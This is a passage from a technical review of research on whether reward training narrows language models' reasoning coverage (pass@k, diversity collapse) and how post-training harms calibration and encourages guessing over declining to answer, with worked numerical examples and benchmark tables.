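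Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. On AIME problems with answers that are hard to guess, the counts were 5 and 4 out of 6. Programming problems provide a better check because a guess almost never passes every test case. The curves crossed on those problems too.

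Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. The judge covered far more solutions than Yue's group could read. However, base models write less orderly solutions, and a judge that marked down valid but untidy reasoning would favour the trained model.

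Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours valid reasoning on average, although the reward checks only the answer. Suppose valid reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time, and half the samples are valid. The average reward is then 0.6, and valid samples average 0.3 above it while flawed ones average 0.3 below. The proof requires only that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. But training can't reinforce valid solutions that the model never samples, so the theorem is compatible with the claim that training reweights existing solutions.

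Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 0.02, one at τ = 0.05 and neither at τ = 0.2, while the trained model covers one problem at every τ up to 0.9. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). When k is large, nearly all the weight falls on values of τ near 0, where a problem counts even if the model solves it very rarely.

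They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested them on versions that differed from the training data. The starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After GRPO, those figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. This confirms that reward training makes models more reliable, which Yue's group does not dispute. The question about rare solutions remains open, because at a high τ a problem counts as unsolved even if the model finds a valid solution once in fifty attempts.

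### Are the gains only sharpening?

Some researchers go further than Yue's group and attribute most of the gain to sharpening, which makes already probable outputs more probable. If they are right, a model could improve without an answer key. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this by training models with the same algorithm but one of two rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other was the log-probability of the output under the starting model, which uses no information about correctness.

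The table averages their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over three competition exams, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 35.6 |
| Log-probability, stopped early | 25.8 | 47.8 |
| Log-probability, full run | 12.3 | 19.6 |
| Correctness, stopped early | 29.7 | 46.7 |
| Correctness, full run | 29.9 | 50.4 |

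The correctness reward did better at k = 1 and remained stable. The log-probability reward improved the model at first, but then the model collapsed. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so this reward favours short replies. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reply has a probability of about 0.35 and a 1,000-token solution about 10⁻⁴⁶. When Mittal and colleagues made all replies the same length during training, the collapse largely disappeared. With this change, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the log-probability reward scored 44.5% on MATH500, compared with 38.2% before training and 50.6% with the correctness reward.

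These results refute the claim that sharpening accounts for all of the benefit. They bear less on Yue's claim, because training on a reward can favor correct solutions that were already among the base model's less probable outputs, without creating new ones. Mittal and colleagues found higher pass@k after training on correctness, but their tabulated results stop at k = 16, where many of Yue's trained models were also ahead of their base models. At that k, early-stopped sharpening scored within three points of the full run trained on correctness, a difference of two or three problems out of 90.

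Better evidence for new abilities would be a higher pass@k at large k on problems whose answers are hard to guess. Wen and colleagues cite a group that reported statistically significant gains for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on a recent programming benchmark. Another group they cite found new patterns of reasoning after training, but also a loss in pass@k. This group suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and had stopped before the model could explore. Coverage fell in Yue's longer runs, but those runs repeated the same 2,000 problems, so they do not test the effect of longer training on a wide range of problems.

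Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from a weakness of GRPO. The model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. Choose 20 problems near the limit, ten that the model barely solves and ten just beyond it. Train the model by likelihood on a teacher's solutions to them.
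3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still gives the model some successes.

Three rounds of the method on each of five models raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The method uses very few teacher solutions, so most of the training is still reinforcement learning. But those solutions contain steps the model could not find by itself, and Yue's group had already found that a teacher can extend what a model solves. The result shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can raise pass@k at large k, but not that rewards alone can.

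### Why solvable problems drop out

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation that leaves room for both sides. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Raising p slightly increases pass@k at the rate

k (1 − p)^(k−1)

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is about 198 at p = 0.001 and practically zero at p = 1/8. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. Further updates on the problem can barely raise pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most often. Most updates in ordinary training are on problems like this.

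A 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the same run, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it came to fail all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved at least once.

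Some of that movement is chance. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts will appear unsolvable in about 60% of tests with 256 samples. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, even without a teacher. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This training never rewarded a correct solution. It gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which shifted probability from those answers to others. Whether the gain counts as a new ability or as easier access to an old one depends on how rare correct solutions must be before we say the model lacks the ability.

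The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with no observed success and none to those the model often solves. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, it roughly matched the base model at k = 256. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on AIME 2025 and MATH500. The method also reduces the weight of positive rewards, so the choice of problems does not account for the whole gain. Stopping training after five passes was a simpler way to avoid much of the loss.

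Training on one problem can also reduce the variety of a model's answers to another. Under GRPO, a question the model has never answered correctly provides no reward signal, so if questions did not affect each other, the model would keep giving the base model's range of answers to it. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tested this by counting the distinct final answers a model gave over the course of training and comparing them with the same number of samples from the unchanged starting model. The model in training gave fewer distinct answers, even to questions it had not yet solved. It solved new questions faster than the starting model at first, but solved fewer in total.

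Song and colleagues conclude that a loss of variety in a model's answers spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. It probably spreads through the network's shared weights, which is also how training on Persian cats changed the answers about Siamese cats in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. The effect is harmful because trying different answers matters most on unsolved questions.

Training can counteract the loss of variety by adding a bonus for final answers the model has rarely given. The simplest bonus is 1/√N for an answer that has appeared N times. It helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results, perhaps because it keeps rewarding answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus worked better, since an answer then earns a bonus only the first three times it appears and a penalty after the fourth. Another version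 penalises repeated answers within the current group of attempts, which improved the balance between accuracy and variety at test time.

A small sample can also lead training towards a wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a simplified model with two groups of solutions, in which training settles on the wrong group before sampling a rare correct solution. The paper predicts that losses will concentrate on problems where correct solutions are rare, which are also the problems where many attempts are useful.

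*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* explains a more severe failure, in which accuracy itself falls abruptly late in training. It defines a strategy as a group of solutions that training makes more or less probable together. To first order, an update on solution j changes the log-probability of solution i by

learning rate × advantage of j × (∇log p(i) · ∇log p(j))

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, rewarding j also makes i more probable. In tests on MATH500, the strategies found this way matched solution methods that people would recognise.

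The paper proves, under assumptions about learning rate and solution length, that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate probability on one strategy per problem. It then argues that accuracy must eventually collapse because a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. This second step is less convincing, since a model needs only one correct strategy to answer a problem. But the collapse did occur in two model families and under five training recipes. To prevent it, the paper proposes having another model suggest several strategies for each training problem and keeping any one from dominating. This made accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than with other training methods.

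### Training towards a wider distribution

One can also change the training objective instead of the problems a model trains on. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pass@k as the objective. Two other methods use divergences and target distributions.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues blame the usual reverse KL penalty, and the absence of any penalty, for the loss of variety. Their method, DPH-RL, works as follows:

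1. Before training, sample eight answers to each problem from the starting model.
2. Put problems with at least six or seven correct answers, depending on the model, into a "near-perfect" set and the rest into an exploration set.
3. Train on the exploration set with rewards and no penalty.
4. On the near-perfect set, replace the reward with a divergence from the starting model, computed on its stored correct answers.

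In the version that uses the forward KL divergence, the last step trains the model to maximize the likelihood of the starting model's own solutions. Li and colleagues compare this step to rehearsal. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to write database queries for the Bird benchmark. The Spider benchmark contains queries of a different kind.

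| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

DPH-RL improved single-answer accuracy and reduced the drop in pass@16, but it did not restore the starting model's coverage. On Bird, its pass@16 was hardly better than with the reverse penalty. Its advantage was larger on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers tested the query-writing models on mathematics problems, average pass@k was 60.4% for the starting model, 52.4% after GRPO, 48.5% with the reverse penalty and 61.0% with DPH-RL's forward version.

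This pattern suggests that the main benefit is less forgetting. The direction of the divergence probably contributes, since intermediate divergences gave better pass@k the closer they were to forward KL. But the stored correct answers are also extra training data, so the experiment does not isolate the direction's effect. A divergence penalty also does not guarantee stable training. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, accuracy still collapsed late in training with a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty.

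*Beyond Mode Collapse* sets a target for each group of sampled answers. Its method, DMPO, gives answer i the target share

exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

where r is the reward and α controls how even the shares are. It then computes the model's own shares from the average log-probability per token of each answer, and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. With α = 0.5, their targets are 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. If the model's shares for the first two are 0.31 and 0.21, the added term raises both, and pushes harder on the second. Like MARA, it aims to make equally good answers equally likely, whereas the usual penalised optimum keeps their starting ratio.

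The paper states that a perfect match would make each answer's probability proportional to exp(r/α), but this does not follow when the shares are based on per-token averages. If two 100-token answers have shares of 0.4 and 0.2, the first is on average twice as probable per token, so it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as a whole. Equal shares mean equal probabilities only when the answers have the same length.

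The tests used optimisation problems such as finding a short route through many cities, which have a vast number of valid solutions but few good ones. The score is each solution's quality relative to a near-optimal one. DMPO scored 43.9% to GRPO's 40.1% on problems given as text, and 43.1% to 38.4% on problems given as pictures. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0%. DMPO's better solutions suggest that the model kept exploring for longer, but the scores do not measure how many different solutions it can still produce for one problem.

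## Comparisons of calibration before and after post-training

Pass@k shows whether a model can still produce a correct answer among many attempts, but someone who sees only one answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. The model's confidence helps with this only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy. Researchers usually find that base models are better calibrated than post-trained ones, but it is harder to establish which part of post-training is responsible.

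### Why likelihood training favours calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the main theoretical argument. Take all the questions on which a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, and suppose it is right on only 60% of them. Counting only the choice between the top answer and everything else, its average loss is

0.6 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.3) = 1.00 bits

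If the model lowered the top answer's probability to 60% on all these questions and scaled up the other answers' probabilities to fill the gap, the loss would be 0.97 bits. This correction doesn't require identifying which answers are wrong. Since training minimises this loss, a well-trained model should already have made it.

The argument is weaker for small errors. Correcting a ten-point gap saves 0.03 bits per question, but correcting a two-point gap saves only about 0.001.

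Cross-entropy works this way because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one lacks this property, so the reward-optimal model in the 60/40 question was overconfident.

Calibration depends on a model's loss on new data, not on its training examples. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident even though they are also trained to maximize likelihood. Developers often keep training a classifier after its loss on test images starts to rise, because its error rate is still falling, while developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises.

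### From tokens to meanings

In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is one token, so calibrated next-token probabilities are enough to give calibrated confidence, but the probability of an answer to an open question is spread over its many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure "semantic confidence". They sample 50 replies to a question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answers are correct.

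Likelihood training never groups texts by meaning, so it is not obvious that it should produce this kind of calibration. The argument that it does has three steps, and only the first has a full proof:

1. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when a certain kind of correction cannot reduce its loss. The correction multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by one factor, which depends only on the model's confidence, and then rescales. The proof covers any way of grouping texts. A further theorem shows that a nearly calibrated model is nearly optimal in this respect, and the reverse.
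2. A base model has already made every correction that is easy to learn. This is an assumption. Earlier work proved a weaker statement, that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, the best of a class of slightly larger networks will have made them.
3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Here the proof shows only that the correction is easy to represent, with a small circuit added to the network. It does not show that training will find it.

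The third step is needed because the model must spread the correction over individual tokens. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. Its first token is "It" with probability 0.5, "Paris" with 0.3 or "Rome" with 0.2, and replies that start with "It" go on to name Paris 80% of the time. The total probability that it answers Paris is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. To lower that total to 0.6, the model has to change the three first-token probabilities to 0.476, 0.257 and 0.267, and reduce the probability of naming Paris after "It" from 0.80 to 0.72. The new total is 0.476 × 0.72 + 0.257 = 0.60.

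To make the right change to "It", the network needs to estimate how often that opening leads to Paris, but it does not need to know the correct answer. The theory therefore predicts that a base model should be calibrated wherever it can predict its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this prediction without an answer key.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added a small set of weights to each model and trained them to immediately produce the model's distribution of final answers. The original model was well calibrated where these weights learned the distribution well. The weights did badly, and calibration was worse, when the original model reasoned step by step and, for the smallest model, when it answered in full sentences. The result fits the theory, but most of the contrast is between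 reasoning and answering directly, so other differences between those two styles could also explain it.

The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data, so it does not guarantee calibration on a test such as TruthfulQA, which collects common human misconceptions.

### The same questions before and after post-training

In their main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K; OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level problems; TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge; and SimpleQA, whose makers selected factual questions that were hard for GPT-4o. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. The combinations of model,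 question set and answer format gave more than 650 tests. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration did not improve with accuracy or size, although earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that it improves with size. A weak model can be calibrated if its samples disagree on the questions it gets wrong.

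The post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The table gives the range of errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Answer style | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.02–0.03 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Full sentence | 0.02–0.03 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Reasoning first | 0.20–0.23 | 0.10–0.15 |

An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its share of wrong answers, so an error of 0.95 means the model was wrong on at least 95% of the problems and gave nearly the same answer every time. The one-word format probably contributed to this error, since these models may handle it badly. But the sentence format also produced large errors, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

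The paper's abstract attributes the worse calibration to reinforcement learning. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the post-trained models used different recipes, some without reinforcement learning. The theory also supports only a weaker claim. It gives a reason to expect calibration after likelihood training but not after other kinds of training, and it does not imply that other kinds must destroy calibration.

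A closer comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated, so most of the miscalibration in this model came from DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning. This fits the loss argument, since supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy and DPO does not.

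However, DPO is not reward training in the sense used here, because the model does not sample texts or receive scores during training. The result shows that preference training can damage calibration, but not how much REINFORCE or GRPO would have damaged it in the same model.

### Why reasoning first also breaks calibration

The last row of the table shows that base models lose calibration without any post-training if they reason before they answer. The third step of the theory explains why. Until a model has worked through a hard problem, it cannot predict which answers it will reach or how often, so it can't work out at the first token which way to adjust its probabilities. The mechanism behind calibration fails for the same reason that reasoning is useful, which is that the model can reach answers it could not have produced at once.

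The base models were underconfident when they reasoned. If a model reaches the correct answer to each of 100 problems in 60% of its attempts, its most common answer is correct on every problem, so accuracy is 100% but confidence is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a low share of the attempts.

When a model is underconfident, training that concentrates probability on its leading answer improves calibration. That may be why the post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions when they reasoned before answering. But such training also raises confidence on problems where the leading answer is wrong, which limits how much it can improve calibration. The post-trained models that reasoned first were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

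### From the GPT-4 report to current models

The best-known comparison, which predates this theory, is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It plots the model's accuracy against its token-probability confidence, before and after post-training with human feedback. On such a plot, a calibrated model follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. The base model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found the same change between the base and chat versions of the open model Llama-2-70B. Both comparisons measure the combined effect of everything the developer did between the two versions.

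Developers have since stopped publishing this information. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Outside researchers can repeat the GPT-4 comparison only on models whose base versions are public.

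Most such comparisons change the prompt format as well as the training, because post-trained models receive their questions in a chat format and base models don't. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two effects. It tested six pairs of open models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each post-trained model answered twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format. The table gives the ECE, computed from the token probabilities of all four options.

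| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the plain prompt and to 0.22 with the chat format. About five-sixths of the increase remains when the format is the same, so the change in the weights is the main cause. Average accuracy also rose, from 68% for the base models to 73% for the post-trained models in the chat format. In each family, the error increased less in the larger model.

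This experiment separates training from format, but like other comparisons of released models, it cannot separate reward training from the other stages.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer on MMLU questions. A language model computes its output in a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the numbers at each layer into provisional probabilities for the answer options. When the two versions chose the same answer, these probabilities stayed close through most of the network, but the post-trained version ended with inflated confidence. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. Post-training can therefore raise confidence without changing the answer or much of the computation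 that leads to it.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct this kind of inflation. It divides the final scores of all options by one number, chosen using questions with known answers. Every option keeps its rank, so accuracy does not change. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.85 and 0.15.

In tests by Luo and colleagues, the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B initially had expected calibration errors of 10.8% and 16.7%. Temperature scaling reduced these to 1.5% and 2.3%. Their own method, which chooses the temperature using the base model instead of labeled answers, reduced the original errors to 2.9% and 2.4%. It also reduced the error of Gemma 3 27B from 23.8% to 5.2%.

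These results suggest that much of the miscalibration on multiple-choice questions is just sharpening, which can be largely undone by adjusting a single number. They don't prove that the adjusted confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, since a model can have a low ECE without doing so.

### Asking a model how confident it is

If post-training distorts a model's token probabilities, a user could instead ask the model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues prompted post-trained models to write their confidence beside their answers. In several closed models, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities, while the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. Asking for the answer and the confidence together sometimes gave very different calibration from asking for them in separate steps. The questions tested factual recall, and the paper leaves open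 whether the finding extends to reasoning or arithmetic.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much worse calibration when they used stated confidence. They showed each model a question with one of its four options filled in as the answer, and measured its confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage given by the model, and the model's choice of one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They repeated this for all four options, three of which are always wrong. The table shows the average ECE over the six pairs of models.

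| Condition | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, chat format, shown as its own answer | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained, chat format, shown as the user's answer | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

In every row, the stated percentage was worse calibrated than the probability of "true". This is consistent with the earlier finding, because Tian and colleagues measured confidence in answers the models had chosen themselves, while most answers in the later experiment were wrong ones that the models might never have given. If a model assigns 90% to every option and a quarter of the options are correct, its calibration error is 0.65. The average error for stated percentages in the chat format was close to this.

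The two experiments also differed in that one compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer itself, while the other compared it with the probability of a judgement about the answer. Stated confidence may be better calibrated than the answer's probability and worse calibrated than the judgement's.

Post-training made all three measures worse. Between 70% and 92% of the increase from the first row to the third was already present with the plain prompt, so the chat format is again the smaller cause. But the base models' stated percentages and phrases were already poorly calibrated. The loss argument gives no reason to expect them to be well calibrated, because it does not cover confidence that a model puts into words.

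### Answers shown as the model's own

In the last two rows of the table, the same post-trained models judged the same answers to the same questions. The answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one case and in the user's message in the other. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn, by 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases.

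Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. When they appeared as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%, so presenting answers as the user's reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it.

The effect also appears outside multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, confidence was on average 8 to 20 points higher for answers in the model's own turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on MMLU, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. The direction is surprising because post-trained models often defer to the user, which would raise confidence in the user's answers.

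Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would otherwise have given another. This inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but it would be a mistake in the multiple-choice tests, where the researchers had inserted the answers. The comparison also has a small flaw. The prompts for percentages and phrases asked about "your answer" in one layout and "the answer" in the other, so wording may account for part of the difference in those two measures.

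The finding suggests an easy remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message before asking how confident it is. When confidence was measured by the probability of "true", this recovered about half of the calibration lost in post-training, averaged over the six models. With phrases as the measure, the calibration error was lower than the base model's. However, the models were so overconfident that anything that lowered their confidence by a similar amount would also have reduced the error.

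The ownership effect shows that the chat format can change a model's confidence in an answer without any change to its weights. Most of the loss of calibration already appears with the plain prompt, so the effect is not evidence that format is the main cause of miscalibration. The experiment did not include base models in the two chat layouts, so it does not show whether post-training created the effect.

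### How often deployed models guess

Users of deployed models seldom see probabilities, so it matters more to them whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, removes questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. It has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

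The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give a correct answer:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

On the October version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B at 8%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, guesses far more often. At maximum effort it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate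 at maximum effort had dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. These two figures are not comparable with the October ones because the questions changed.

A high rate does not always mean many wrong answers. A model that knew only 20% of the answers and guessed on 15% of the rest would give as many wrong answers as Claude Fable 5.2, 12 in every 100. The rate also does not measure calibration, because it is calculated without any confidence figures. A model that answered every question and gave a perfectly calibrated probability for each answer could have a rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

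There is a plausible link to reward training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than declining. The same applies to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, as it does in the benchmark's net score, guessing would beat declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

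But the published rates cannot show how much of the guessing comes from such rewards, because they cover only finished products, not the base models or the stages in between. A base model would also be a poor comparison, because it has not been taught when to decline a question. The rate can also change with supervised examples of declining, the developer's instructions, the effort setting and how much the model knows, since its knowledge determines which questions are left to guess on. Rates differ widely among current models and dropped between two OpenAI models, so heavy guessing is not an unavoidable result of post-training. Attributing it to the reward would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

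## Experiments that reward correctness alone or also score confidence

Several groups have trained models in ways that differ mainly in the reward. They started from the usual reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of confidence. Most of the groups measured confidence rather than how often a model guesses.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability p of being correct and states its confidence as q. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is p for every value of q. The same answer gets the same reward whether the model says it is 99% sure or 5% sure, so the model has no incentive to bring q closer to p.

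*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that grading answers only as right or wrong favours guessing over declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove that it holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Since most benchmarks grade this way, developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess. The proof does not measure how much guessing this incentive has caused.

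The same work explains why base models make factual errors, using facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the training examples contain a fact that occurs only once, a calibrated base model will give false answers at least about 20% of the time, provided the training set is large and each question has many possible wrong answers. (Calibrated here means only that statements to which the model assigns more than a certain probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text.) A model that declined to answer in all such cases would avoid the errors, but it could not be calibrated in this sense. Post-training therefore has to teach the model when to decline, and right-or-wrong grading discourages declining.

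The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. Answering earns 0.2 points on average if the chance of being right is 80%, and loses 0.2 points if it is 70%.

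OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a widely used chatbot that was asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The differences between its answers showed that it was uncertain, though none of the answers indicated this.

### Calibration during reward training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked calibration while training Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

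| Confidence measure | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Calibration error fell on both measures, but this does not mean the model became better at judging its answers, because when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks even if its confidence stays the same. AUROC fell on both measures, and after training the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

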